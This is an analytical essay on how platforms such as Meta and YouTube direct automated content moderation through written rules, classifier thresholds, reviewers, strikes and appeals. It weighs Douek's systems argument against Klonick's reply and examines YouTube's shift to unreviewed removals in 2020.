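# How large platforms direct automated content moderation through written policy, and what their record shows

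## How written rules become billions of moderation decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos, comments and accounts an online platform will remove, restrict or leave alone. On the largest platforms, software now does most of it. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and their owner, Meta, removes millions of posts and accounts daily, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Meta's staff write the rules that the software enforces, set the confidence level it must reach before it acts, and check samples of the results.

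People can direct content moderation at two levels. In decision-level direction, a person considers and settles each case. In policy-level direction, people set the rules, thresholds, checks and remedies, and software or staff apply them to each item. Facebook began close to decision-level direction. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), users reported things they thought inappropriate and employees looked at each one. Most moderation now uses policy-level direction, and how far the people who set a policy control what happens under it depends on how the policy is turned into individual decisions.

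### From one page to a rulebook

*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) uses interviews with former executives and moderators, and leaked documents, to reconstruct how the rules grew. Until 2009 Facebook's moderators worked from about one page of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, an early employee, remembered her training as little more than "Feel bad? Take it down". In mid-2006 a team of ten at YouTube also had a one-page list, which grew into a six-page booklet within months. In 2009 Dave Willner wrote most of Facebook's first full rulebook, which was about 15,000 words long. By the time of Klonick's study it ran to more than eighty pages.

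Klonick describes the change as a move from standards, such as "don't drive too fast", to rules, such as a limit of 65 miles an hour. A standard can fit the individual case better, but only if the people applying it agree on what it means. Facebook lost that agreement when its users stopped being mostly American students and its reviewers worked in Dublin and Hyderabad as well as California. Willner pointed out that forty students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. So the rulebook replaced judgements with observable features. A threat counted as credible if it gave three of four details: time, place, method and target. Under that test, reviewers escalated a threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party but not a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve. In India, trainers reintroduced a standard when they gave new reviewers a list of observable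 features of sexualised pictures that ended with a "feel bad" catch-all. Within a day or two, the reviewers were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

Users saw little of this. Facebook's public Community Standards are a shorter statement of principle, based partly on internal rules that already existed, and they change less often than the internal text. In 2017 the *Guardian* published a set of the company's training slides. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, found in them a jumble of decision trees, worked examples and traces of old controversies. The slides showed, for example, a policy on Holocaust denial that users could not have learned from the public rules. Fourteen countries had laws against it, but Facebook blocked it only in the four that had pressed the company about it.

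Up to this stage, a fairly small number of people make all the choices. Gillespie estimated that a few hundred people, most of them young, white and Californian, oversee policy at the big platforms. At YouTube, a group of executives reviews each proposed policy, and the company's top leaders, including the chief executive, give final approval. Before a proposal gets that far, staff ask whether thousands of moderators could enforce it consistently, so the need to apply a rule at scale shapes it before anyone applies it.

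### Matching and scoring

Software can recognise a copy of something that people have already judged, or it can predict how people would judge something new.

PhotoDNA is a Microsoft tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse. It turns each known image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives every square a number. The resulting signature, or hash, still matches after small alterations to the image, so a platform can check each upload against a bank of signatures in the moment before the picture appears. The software determines only whether the upload matches a signature in the bank. An international child-protection centre and the US Department of Homeland Security maintain the bank, which covered about 720,000 images at the time of Klonick's study.

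Looser matching catches edited copies but can also catch content with a different meaning, so someone has to decide how similar two items must be to count as a match. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline. A screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top should count as a match, but a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate should not.

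Platforms use a classifier for material that is not in any bank. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule. People label examples as violating or innocent, and the model learns which features go with which label. A new classifier at Meta may produce low-confidence predictions, so reviewers make the final decision, and the model learns from thousands of these decisions.

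Gillespie identified two limits of this method. First, a classifier detects a measurable stand-in for what the rule forbids. A tool sold as a pornography detector, for example, detects naked bodies, and a platform that relies on it may be tempted to widen its rule to all nudity because it can enforce that. Second, the labels record past judgements, so the model repeats their biases and has no examples of abuse that emerged later. The people who choose and label the examples are therefore partly making policy, though none of their choices appear in the Community Standards. Gillespie also thought the tools of 2018 were too unreliable to remove posts on their own, but automatic removal is now routine. In 2026 Meta began shifting enforcement to newer AI systems while leaving policy-writing and the highest-impact decisions to people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

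### Thresholds

At Meta, a classifier scores a post, and a separate enforcement system then deletes it, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a reviewer. People set the threshold score above which the software acts. YouTube removes content automatically only when its systems have high confidence, and sends other suspect items to trained reviewers.

People can change a threshold quickly without rewriting the rule. After the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds for its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, according to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta launched in 2020 to review its decisions. Meta now automatically removed posts whose scores would have been too low for removal in September. It did this to put safety first, the Oversight Board (2024)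 explained, but the change also made it more likely to remove posts that broke no rule. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, PBS reported in *Meta’s oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*.

### Reviewers, escalation and appeals

Human reviewers check items that classifiers can't classify with enough confidence and items that users report, or "flag". In 2016, Facebook users flagged more than a million items a day, the great majority of which broke no rule. Software prioritizes the reports by the category the user picks, so that a reviewer sees a possible suicide before a possible insult.

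Klonick found three tiers of reviewer at Facebook. Outsourced staff in places such as the Philippines, India and Ireland did most of the daily work. For each item, they could confirm the violation, reject the report, or escalate. Their supervisors handled urgent cases, rechecked random samples of front-line decisions, and settled items on which two front-line reviewers had disagreed. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters handled the rest. The rulebook also required reviewers to escalate certain subjects, including credible threats and burning Turkish flags. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the company now routes items by language and subject expertise, and reviewers can pass hard ones to specialists in its operations and policy teams.

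A front-line reviewer's handling of an item probably does not count as decision-level direction. Gillespie describes reviewers who had seconds for each item, saw little of the surrounding conversation, and worked for managers who scored them on speed as well as accuracy. The people who wrote the rulebook wanted every reviewer to reach the same answer. A member of Facebook's policy team told Gillespie that the operation was like UPS, not a classroom or a courtroom.

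Facebook's removal of a famous photograph in September 2016 shows the difference between applying a policy and directing a single decision. The company deleted Nick Ut's 1972 picture of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack from a Norwegian journalist's post, then deleted it again when a national newspaper and the prime minister posted it. Gillespie points out that a paid reviewer almost certainly made the first removal, and made it correctly by the company's standards, since Facebook's trainers had used that very picture as an example of what to delete. Much of the press, however, took the removal for a thoughtless or automatic error. The reviewers who took the picture down were applying a policy. The company directed a decision about this particular photograph only when it reconsidered and reinstated it, after more than a week of criticism.

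The other way to get a decision reviewed is to appeal it, and the platform's staff decide what users may appeal and who hears the appeals. At the time of Klonick's study, Facebook accepted appeals over suspended accounts and pages but not over individual posts, while YouTube and Twitter accepted both. Meta's users can now appeal the removal of a single post. Appeals are an incomplete check on the whole system because they bring up only the errors that somebody notices and bothers to dispute.

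### Penalties short of removal

Meta groups its responses to content as "remove, reduce and inform". Reducing means demoting content, and informing can mean adding a warning screen that viewers have to click through. The Oversight Board accepted a warning screen for two videos that Meta had removed under the lowered thresholds of late 2023. According to Klonick, YouTube's reviewers could approve a video, restrict it to adults, reject it without penalty, or reject it and add a strike to the account.

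Facebook penalizes users according to how many strikes they have accumulated for breaking its rules. The first strike normally brings a warning, and two to six bring temporary limits on features such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and each one after that for thirty, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Users who keep breaking the rules lose their accounts. If Meta finds that a post broke no rule, it restores the post and cancels the strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and the company may disable an account after a single violation if it is among the most serious, such as posting child sexual exploitation.

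Staff can adjust this ladder without changing the rules about content. In 2023 Meta relaxed it but kept the same grounds for removing posts. One reason, according to Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), was that the company knew some of its removals were mistaken and did not want a few low-severity strikes to silence people. The harm from a classifier's mistake therefore depends partly on the penalty schedule, which different people may have written.

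### Measuring error

Four measures describe how well the apparatus works:

- Precision = removals that broke a rule ÷ all removals
- Recall = removals that broke a rule ÷ all posts that broke a rule
- False positive rate = removals that broke no rule ÷ all posts that broke no rule
- Prevalence = views of rule-breaking posts ÷ all views

A false positive is an item that was acted on although it broke no rule. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false positives, but they divide by different totals, so they can look very different on the same day.

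To estimate precision, Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label it again. According to Meta's *Precision*, two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to break ties, and the company reports the result as a 95% confidence interval. Meta uses this estimate to calculate the number of wrongful removals. It calculates the number separately for each policy area and then adds the results, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes, because spam removals run to hundreds of millions a quarter and would otherwise obscure the error rate for a smaller category such as incitement.

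Recall is harder to measure because the missed posts are scattered among everything the platform left up. For years companies advertised a different number, the share of removed content that software had found before any user reported it. That share had passed 97% for hate speech on Facebook by 2021, but Meta conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that it does not measure what the software missed. The company preferred prevalence, which counts the violations that people saw.

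*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that go to content that breaks a policy. Violations are so rare that a plain random sample would contain hardly any, so Pinterest gives items a higher chance of selection if they have more views or higher risk scores from a classifier. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, using risk scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by between 6 and 11.4 for the same labelling budget. A language model labels the sample after being tested against examples labelled by policy experts, and people continue to check some of its labels. The labelling does not depend on the enforcement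 threshold, so changing the threshold does not change how prevalence is measured.

Labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If a labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of innocent items, the true prevalence is (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f). If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller who catches every violation but wrongly marks one innocent item in a thousand will report about 0.2%. Something similar seems to have happened on Instagram in late 2025, when measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained and organised the reviewers who label the samples.

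### What a threshold trades away

To see why the choice of threshold matters, suppose users publish 1 billion posts and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, break a rule. The same classifier can run at either of two thresholds, and the stricter one requires a higher score before the software removes a post.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
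| Violating posts removed | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | about 47% | about 87.5% |

At the looser setting, the software wrongly removes only one innocent post in a thousand, but more than half of what it removes is innocent because innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1. Gillespie mentions a nudity detector with 94% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and asks whether such numbers are good. On this platform, it would remove almost 50 million innocent posts to catch 940,000 violations, a precision of under 2%. Errors can also look rarer when they are reported as a share of all posts instead of removed posts. The looser setting wrongly removes just under 0.1% of all posts, so its operator could truthfully report what Meta reported for its own platforms in 2026, that less than 0.1% of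 content was removed in error. That figure does not show precision, which Meta publishes separately.

Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one spares 899,100 innocent posts and lets through 200,000 more violations, or about 4.5 innocent posts spared for each added violation. The looser setting is better only if leaving up one more violation is at least 4.5 times as bad as removing one innocent post. Many people would accept that trade-off for incitement to murder, but probably few would for mild insults. If each removal also carries a strike or closes an account, a false positive does more harm, which strengthens the case for the stricter setting.

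A platform could instead send the posts that fall between the two thresholds, about 1.1 million in every billion, to human reviewers. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 3,050 hours, or around 380 eight-hour shifts, and the reviewers would also make mistakes. How many reviewers to employ is part of the same decision.

Neither the classifier nor any single case can determine which setting is right, and the difference between the two policies is visible only in the totals. Someone whose innocent post is removed receives the same notice at both settings. An investigator could establish that the removal was a mistake and still not know whether the threshold was badly chosen, because the stricter setting also removes 99,900 innocent posts and the looser one also leaves 100,000 violations up.

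## The argument for judging moderation as a system, and the replies to it

The systems argument is the claim that regulators and the public should judge content moderation by its design choices and patterns of error, not by single decisions. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek developed it in two long law-review articles. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, attacked a picture of moderation that she thought most regulators and scholars shared. In this picture a platform resembles a court system: it writes something like legislation, moderators apply it to one post after another, and users who lose can appeal. Lawmakers who think of moderation this way try to make platforms accountable by giving users the rights that courts give litigants, such as notice, reasons and a further appeal. Douek's case against this approach has four premises and a conclusion:

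1. A platform that makes millions of decisions will make many mistakes, however it enforces its rules.
2. People make the most consequential choices before any particular post comes up for a decision.
3. The users who appeal are not a representative sample of the people whom mistakes affect.
4. Correcting a single mistake leaves its cause in place.
5. Therefore, more rights of individual appeal will produce "accountability theatre" instead of accountability.

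### What appeals miss

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. That count leaves out spam, fake accounts and every post that Facebook considered and left up. If Facebook had been right about 99% of the content it acted on, it would still have made about 11,000 mistakes a day. Journalists will therefore always be able to find absurd removals, however good the system is. Some errors are unavoidable at this scale, but a company could use that fact to excuse an error rate it could have lowered.

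The threshold is one of many choices that people make before any case arises. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek gave the example of the Russian influence operations around the 2016 US election. Much of what the operatives posted, including a Bernie Sanders colouring book, was unobjectionable on its own, and platforms learned to remove such accounts for the way they acted together. Platforms also share a database of terrorist images and act on the verdicts of outside fact-checkers. Douek tried hard to find out how often TikTok removes posts on a fact-checker's word, but could not. Security teams, not moderators, carry out removals for coordinated behaviour, and they keep their methods secret to make evasion harder, according to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a summary of a draft of Douek's article. An appeal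 over whether a post broke a rule does not address any of these choices.

Douek argued that the people who appeal are unrepresentative, citing a quarterly report from Meta's Oversight Board. The board had received 20 appeals to restore the user's own content for every appeal to remove someone else's. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. The ratio alone does not prove her point, because a fair sample of a platform's mistakes can also be lopsided. On the imaginary platform with a billion posts, wrongful removals outnumber missed violations by ten to one at the looser threshold. But people probably care more about losing their own post than about somebody else's staying up, and sometimes nobody has a reason to complain. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, many of the relevant conversations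 took place in private groups whose members welcomed them.

A successful appeal may also change nothing beyond the one case. A 2022 review of Douek's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that a moderator can put a post back up without changing the training or design that led to its removal. Suppose the imaginary platform uses the looser threshold, one in twenty of the people whose posts it wrongly removes appeals, and the reviewers are never wrong. Appeals would restore about 50,000 posts and leave about 949,000 wrongly removed posts down. The stricter threshold would have spared about 18 times as many posts as the appeals restored. It would also have let through more violations, and the people harmed by those violations have no part in an appeal.

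Individual review also costs money and slows moderation down, and Douek knew of no evidence that it makes decisions more accurate. She wanted to see data for the common assumption that a human reviewer will improve on the software. She had also read many of the reports in which platforms count their removals, and still did not know how well Facebook enforces its rules. In her view, the large companies encourage the comparison with courts because it keeps regulators away from the more important choices the companies make.

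### Choosing which errors to prefer

In her 2021 article, Douek proposed replacing case-by-case correctness with two principles, proportionality and probability. She argued that they had already displaced "posts-as-trumps", her term for the platform equivalent of American free-speech law's strong protection of individuals. Under that law, courts will strike down a statute that restricts too much protected speech, even if most of what it restricts is speech the government may ban. Proportionality means that a platform may limit speech to protect other interests, such as safety or privacy, but needs a stronger justification for a heavier restriction. Probability means accepting that the platform will get some cases wrong whatever it does, and deciding which kind of mistake it would rather make.

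The article opens with Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks, announced on 6 March 2020 to stop pandemic profiteering. A month later the *New York Times* reported that the company's software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. BuzzFeed found that scammers' mask advertisements were still running, so Facebook was making both kinds of mistake under the same rule. Whether the ban was a good idea depended partly on which mistake was worse and how often each would happen, so Facebook could not sensibly write the rule first and work out enforcement later. In June it narrowed the ban to allow advertisements for non-medical masks.

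The right balance can change from week to week. Before the trial over George Floyd's killing, Douek recalled, Facebook enforced its rules more strictly against posts that seemed inflammatory or false. Strict enforcement also removes more speech that people value, so Facebook did not do this all the time. In the war in Ukraine, gory footage that a classifier might normally flag was also evidence for future war-crimes trials, so false positives were especially harmful. A censor who doesn't mind false positives hardly faces this problem. Such a censor can suppress discussion of the disappearance of the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai by deleting every mention of tennis, including posts from parents arranging lessons.

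Facebook said that its temporary measures were worth the additional false positives. Douek had no way of knowing whether that was true, and found this unacceptable. Her complaint shows why the systems argument calls for aggregate data. Outsiders can assess a choice between errors only if they know roughly how many of each kind it produces, and they can't learn that from notices to individual users, however many are sent.

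### Walls, plans and audits

The remedies in the 2022 article follow from its premises. If the important choices are made before any case arises, regulators should examine those choices, and if individual complaints are a poor guide to the error rate, someone should measure that rate.

One proposal is to separate the staff who enforce the rules from the staff responsible for growth, advertising or lobbying. Douek cited reports that Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams had interfered in enforcement decisions. Users could appeal such biased decisions, but she thought it would be quicker and more effective to keep those teams out of enforcement, just as banks and government agencies separate staff whose incentives conflict.

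Platforms would also publish a yearly plan explaining the purpose of their rules, how they would enforce them and what might go wrong. They would keep data about their decisions and disclose where their errors fell, how well measures short of removal worked and how product changes affected users. Governments that asked for removals through special channels would have to do so on the record. Douek also wanted quality checks and audits, an outside regulator to receive complaints, and what she called aggregated claims. In an aggregated claim, as Pluralistic describes it, reviewers would search all the decisions against users under one rule over some period for a common fault.

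None of these measures would determine which posts a platform should remove or how many mistakes it may make. Douek thought that the US Constitution would prevent the government from setting an error rate, and that regulators knew too little to impose particular designs. Twitter had found that 40% more people opened an article when prompted to read it before sharing it. She admired the result but would not require the prompt by law, since most platforms have no retweet button and the prompt might not work in five years. She hoped that published plans would let companies and regulators learn from one another until they knew enough to set firmer standards. Cory Doctorow, writing in Pluralistic, found her critique crisper than her recommendations. That seems fair, because a company could publish a plan, build the wall, pass the audit and still choose a threshold that most of its users would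 reject.

### An older problem in benefit offices

Douek borrowed much of this from administrative law, where scholars had been arguing about individual hearings and quality control for decades. Mashaw's *How Much of What Quality?* (1980) examined the US Social Security Administration's disability programme, which processed about 1.3 million cases a year. Claimants could appeal a refusal at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judges' award rates varied widely, so a claimant's chances depended partly on who heard the case. Any one decision in a close case may look reasonable, so the unfairness is visible only when the judges' award rates are compared.

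Mashaw considered how much the agency should spend to decide disability claims accurately. The average claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. A wrong decision leaves the $30,000 with the wrong party rather than destroying it, and the harm depends on how much the claimant needed the money. Mashaw therefore thought it too simple to count each avoided error as a $30,000 saving. On that calculation, preventing one error in every hundred claims would save $300 per claim and justify a 60% larger administrative budget. Refusing a severely disabled person is a grave error. Misjudging a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back, whose claim the agency could reasonably grant or refuse, does much less harm and is harder to detect. So it made sense for quality reviewers to concentrate on clear errors.

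The same reasoning applies to a platform's checks on its moderators. A wrongly removed news report deserves more of the checkers' time than a swimsuit photograph at the edge of the nudity rule. Mashaw also considered a rule that would decide every close case for the claimant, or every close case against. He thought the agency could justify such a rule only if it had reason to believe that one kind of error was systematically worse. A platform's staff make the same judgement when they set a threshold.

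Mashaw did not think quality control could replace hearings. To make the judges more consistent, the agency could use a grid that turned age, education, work experience and physical capacity into an answer. But a claimant might then win or lose because he was 45 and not 44, and people who expect a judgement on their own circumstances would find that hard to accept. Facebook's test for a credible threat has the same strength and weakness. Since most cases that reached a hearing were close, Mashaw suggested that the hearing's main function was to make the outcome legitimate. An independent judge who listened to the claimant did this well, even if he was no more likely to be correct.

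Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, extended the case for quality control to automated government decisions. Programmers change rules when they turn them into code, and courts cannot review those changes, so Citron proposed that carefully designed quality control partly replace the adversarial procedures that automation had made ineffective.

Later evidence about benefit agencies supports Douek's diagnosis but raises a problem for her remedy. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off a person's welfare payments, on the premise that court-like rights would make decisions more accurate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues report in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that agencies deciding cases in bulk have nevertheless struggled to reach adequate accuracy. They then tested the usual alternative, quality assurance, on more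 than 500,000 cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board picked cases at random and had a select team of lawyers correct legal errors in the draft decisions. The official aim was to reduce the number of cases that courts would send back. Because the selection was random, any difference in later outcomes should have been due to the review, but the reviewed cases fared no better than the rest. The board was using the programme to make its decisions look accurate to Congress.

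That system-level check also produced accountability theatre. Ames and colleagues concluded that neither courts nor internal management would solve the problem alone, and recommended combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better management. One failed programme doesn't show that audits of platforms would fail, but Douek cannot assume that they would avoid the fault she finds in appeals.

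### Klonick's reply

Kate Klonick published the longest objection, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). Douek had treated Klonick's 2018 study of Facebook's rules and reviewers as a main source of the court-like picture. Klonick replied that no such standard picture existed. She said Douek had built it from a footnote listing eight works, without explaining the choice, and had quoted several of them misleadingly. For example, Douek cited Rebecca MacKinnon's remark that Facebook's policy staff act as lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but MacKinnon's preceding sentences describe a system that combines automated detection with human review. Douek also quoted Kyle Langvardt on the legal profession's habit of answering every problem with a hearing, but Langvardt goes on to warn that individual challenges will not translate into anything systemic. Klonick's own study had stated that software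 did the vast majority of moderation and had argued against First Amendment analogies.

Klonick also saw no evidence that scholars were to blame for what lawmakers did. Newspaper stories about single outrageous removals seemed to her a more likely influence than a small group of academics.

Much of this complaint is justified on the evidence Klonick presents. Douek had observed in 2021 that Klonick's study discusses automated moderation only briefly, and both may be right, since an article can say that software does most of the moderation without discussing that software at length. But the dispute is over who said what first and who misled the regulators. If earlier scholars had already described moderation as a system full of trade-offs, Douek's premises are less original, but that does not make them less true. Klonick accepts most of them. She agrees that perfection is impossible, that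 single decisions are an imperfect way to give the system feedback, and that individual remedies at this scale often come too late and offer too little.

Klonick's next objection does address Douek's argument. Individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who wants to understand the whole has to study them too. Klonick also argues that Douek, by contrasting an old approach that fails with a new one that would succeed, invites lawmakers to discard procedural protections that campaigners had worked for years to obtain. The two approaches could work together. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, contains both appeal rights and duties to assess wider risks.

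Douek might answer that she never denied the value of single cases. She has described individual errors as possible warning signs, and her aggregated claims would be hard to assemble if nobody could complain. But she also told Hendrix that her first message to legislators was to stop, because individual appeal rights were going to be "a waste of time". Klonick's warning is a fair response to that. The premises show that appeals are not enough, but not that platforms would be more accountable without them.

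Appeals can reveal new kinds of mistakes, but they can mislead about how common mistakes are. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts in each of two languages, and half of the affected users appeal in one language but only one in twenty in the other. Perfect reviewers would uncover 50 mistakes in the first language and 5 in the second, so a manager who looked only at appeals would send engineers to fix only the first. A random sample of removals in both languages would show that the problem was equally common. The 55 successful appeals would still be useful, because they might reveal a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to look for, such as a slang word that the classifier misreads. Government agencies already combine appeals and sampling. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure, and its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*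 defines quality assurance as a way to find and fix both individual and systemic problems.

Klonick also doubted that Douek's remedies would avoid becoming theatre themselves. She cited the management scholar Ethan Bernstein, who found that watching factory workers more closely could make their behaviour harder to detect, so that managers felt in control while learning less. A platform that must publish an annual plan could respond in the same way. Jotwell's otherwise admiring review also warned of compliance for show. Together with the failure at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, this is a serious objection to published plans and internal quality checks. It has less force against an audit in which outsiders draw their own sample of decisions and judge them again, because the company has less control over what they see.

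Klonick disagreed with Douek most sharply about the power of government. She thought Douek's proposals were modest, except that a new public agency would enforce them and might later create "more specific standards and mandates". To justify such an agency, Douek had argued that speech is not so special and that many disputes over moderation are really commercial. Klonick replied that the law protects publishers even though they sell books and newspapers for profit. She worried most about officials checking the "quality" of moderation. Douek had admitted that people disagree deeply about what quality means, but thought it would be worse not to try to define it. Klonick thought that giving an agency open-ended power to enforce an undefined standard on citizens' speech was one of the worst things one could do to a democracy. The agency would also be working on automated filtering, the part of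 moderation that the public is least able to see.

This objection doesn't undermine the four premises, since error rates and thresholds matter just as much if no government can be trusted to supervise them. It applies to the remedy, and its force depends on the agency's powers, such as whether it could limit how often a company wrongly removes posts or only require the company to disclose the rate. Douek wanted regulators to examine how well platforms enforce their own rules, and said that laws tied to the social harm of speech would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. Still, an official who can demand an explanation of a threshold can also hint at a better one. Douek herself worries about governments that pressure platforms in private, but she says less about what would stop her regulator from doing the same.

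### What individual appeals are for

Even a perfectly audited system would wrongly remove some people's posts and close some people's accounts. A low error rate does not help a shopkeeper who has lost the page through which customers found the shop, but an appeal might. Klonick's defence of procedural rights is strongest in such cases, and Douek's earlier article partly agrees with it. Douek wrote that platforms should offer robust protections before they remove someone altogether, while lesser ones may be enough when they merely attach a link to every post that mentions 5G. On this view, platforms should offer more process where a mistake would do more harm, much as Mashaw thought that an agency should spend more to avoid its worst errors. That is a better guide for lawmakers than requiring a human appeal for everything or adding no new appeal rights.

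It is harder to say whether an appeal also makes a decision legitimate. The claimants Mashaw studied had in-person hearings before an independent judge. A platform's user may get a review by the same company that made the first decision, with no hearing and little explanation. If that review neither improves the decision nor gives the user a chance to be heard, Douek's word for it fits.

People may also want to dispute the rule itself, not only its application to them. Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), describe the case of Manny Marotta, a history graduate whose Instagram account reported the events of a hundred years earlier as if they were news. In July 2021 he posted that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party, with a photograph. Instagram's software removed the post, and the company rejected his appeal, saying the post related to "violence or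 dangerous organizations". Elkin-Koren and Perel object to the lack of any public argument about the removal, and are less concerned with whether it was right. A court would have weighed the post's educational value against the danger of misleading or inciting people. Another court might have disagreed, and citizens could have criticised the reasoning or campaigned to change the law. A classifier applies a single trade-off that people outside the company can neither see nor dispute.

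Like Douek, they think that ordinary legal procedures cannot cope with the volume, so they propose building disagreement into the software. One of their suggestions, a contesting algorithm inspired by the adversarial trial, would make room for competing views of where the trade-off should lie. Another, modelled on the separation of powers, would divide the moderation system's functions. The proposal addresses whether the rules themselves are right, which plans and audits leave out. An audit can show that a company enforces its rule on dangerous organisations accurately without examining whether the rule should cover a history lesson. But someone would have to choose the values built into the contesting algorithm, and if the platform chose them, it would control both sides of the dispute.

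## YouTube and Facebook in 2020, when software replaced absent reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content reviewers home because of COVID-19, and for several months software made decisions that people would normally have checked. Many reviewers could not do the job from home because they lacked the equipment or because the companies worried about users' privacy and about contractors watching disturbing material without proper support, in homes where children might see it. Douek, in Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, called the change a "natural experiment" and asked platforms to keep the data and let researchers study it. The pandemic had suddenly reduced human review while the rules on subjects such as extremism, child safety and self-harm changed little. The experiment was imperfect because platforms also banned many false claims about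 the virus in the same weeks.

### YouTube's wider net

YouTube's reviewers normally clear millions of suspect videos every quarter, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, YouTube saw two options. It could remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave up more videos that broke the rules. Or it could let software remove suspect videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rules.

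YouTube chose to remove more content. On 16 March, it announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review. Google, its parent company, warned in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that the software was not always as accurate as reviewers and that appeals might take longer.

YouTube left most of its rules unchanged but changed how it enforced them. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other areas, and removals of videos that its systems suspected in those two areas more than tripled. Some of these videos showed dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube issued no strike unless it was very confident that the video broke a rule. It also put extra resources into appeals because it expected more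 mistakes.

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals from YouTube's transparency reports. The last three rows of the table are derived from those totals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals ÷ removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
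| Reinstatements ÷ appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements ÷ removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed almost the same share of removals as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. Comment removals tripled, from 694 million to 2.1 billion. Channel closures stayed at about 2 million, perhaps partly because YouTube had decided to withhold strikes.

### How many of the removals were mistakes?

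The 161,000 videos that YouTube reinstated, 1.4% of those it removed, are a rough minimum for its mistakes. If the people who appealed were typical, half of all removals, or about 5.7 million videos, would have been mistakes. They probably were not typical, because 3.2 million of the removed videos were spam, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and spammers have little reason to appeal. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2020) quotes the *Financial Times* as writing that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, but this does not narrow the range much.

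The change between the two quarters is more informative. Suppose that the same fraction of wronged uploaders appealed in each quarter, and that YouTube judged their appeals by the same standard. Wrongful removals then grew as fast as reinstatements, almost fourfold, while total removals did not quite double. On these assumptions precision fell, but whether the bargain was a good one depends on how many of the first quarter's removals were wrong:

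| | If 5% of first-quarter removals were wrong | If 20% were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, first quarter | 0.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Wrongful removals, second quarter | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Added wrongful removals | 0.9 million | 3.6 million |
| Added correct removals | 4.4 million | 1.7 million |

If 5% of removals were mistaken, YouTube caught about five additional violations for each additional mistake; if 20% were, it caught about one for every two. The appeals data fit both rates. About one in seven wronged uploaders would have appealed at the lower rate and about one in thirty at the higher, and neither seems implausible. To find out which rate was closer, someone would have had to review a random sample of removals again.

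The assumption about appeals may also be wrong. Uploaders who received no strike had less to gain from appealing, so wrongful removals may have grown more than the estimated fourfold. But people stuck at home, whom YouTube had told to expect mistakes, may have appealed more readily. In a later quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, users appealed 5.1% of about 9.5 million removals, and YouTube reinstated 15% of the appealed videos. That overturn rate was well below the 25% of early 2020, but YouTube reinstated a slightly larger share of all removed videos. The lower overturn rate may therefore reflect more hopeless appeals rather than greater accuracy.

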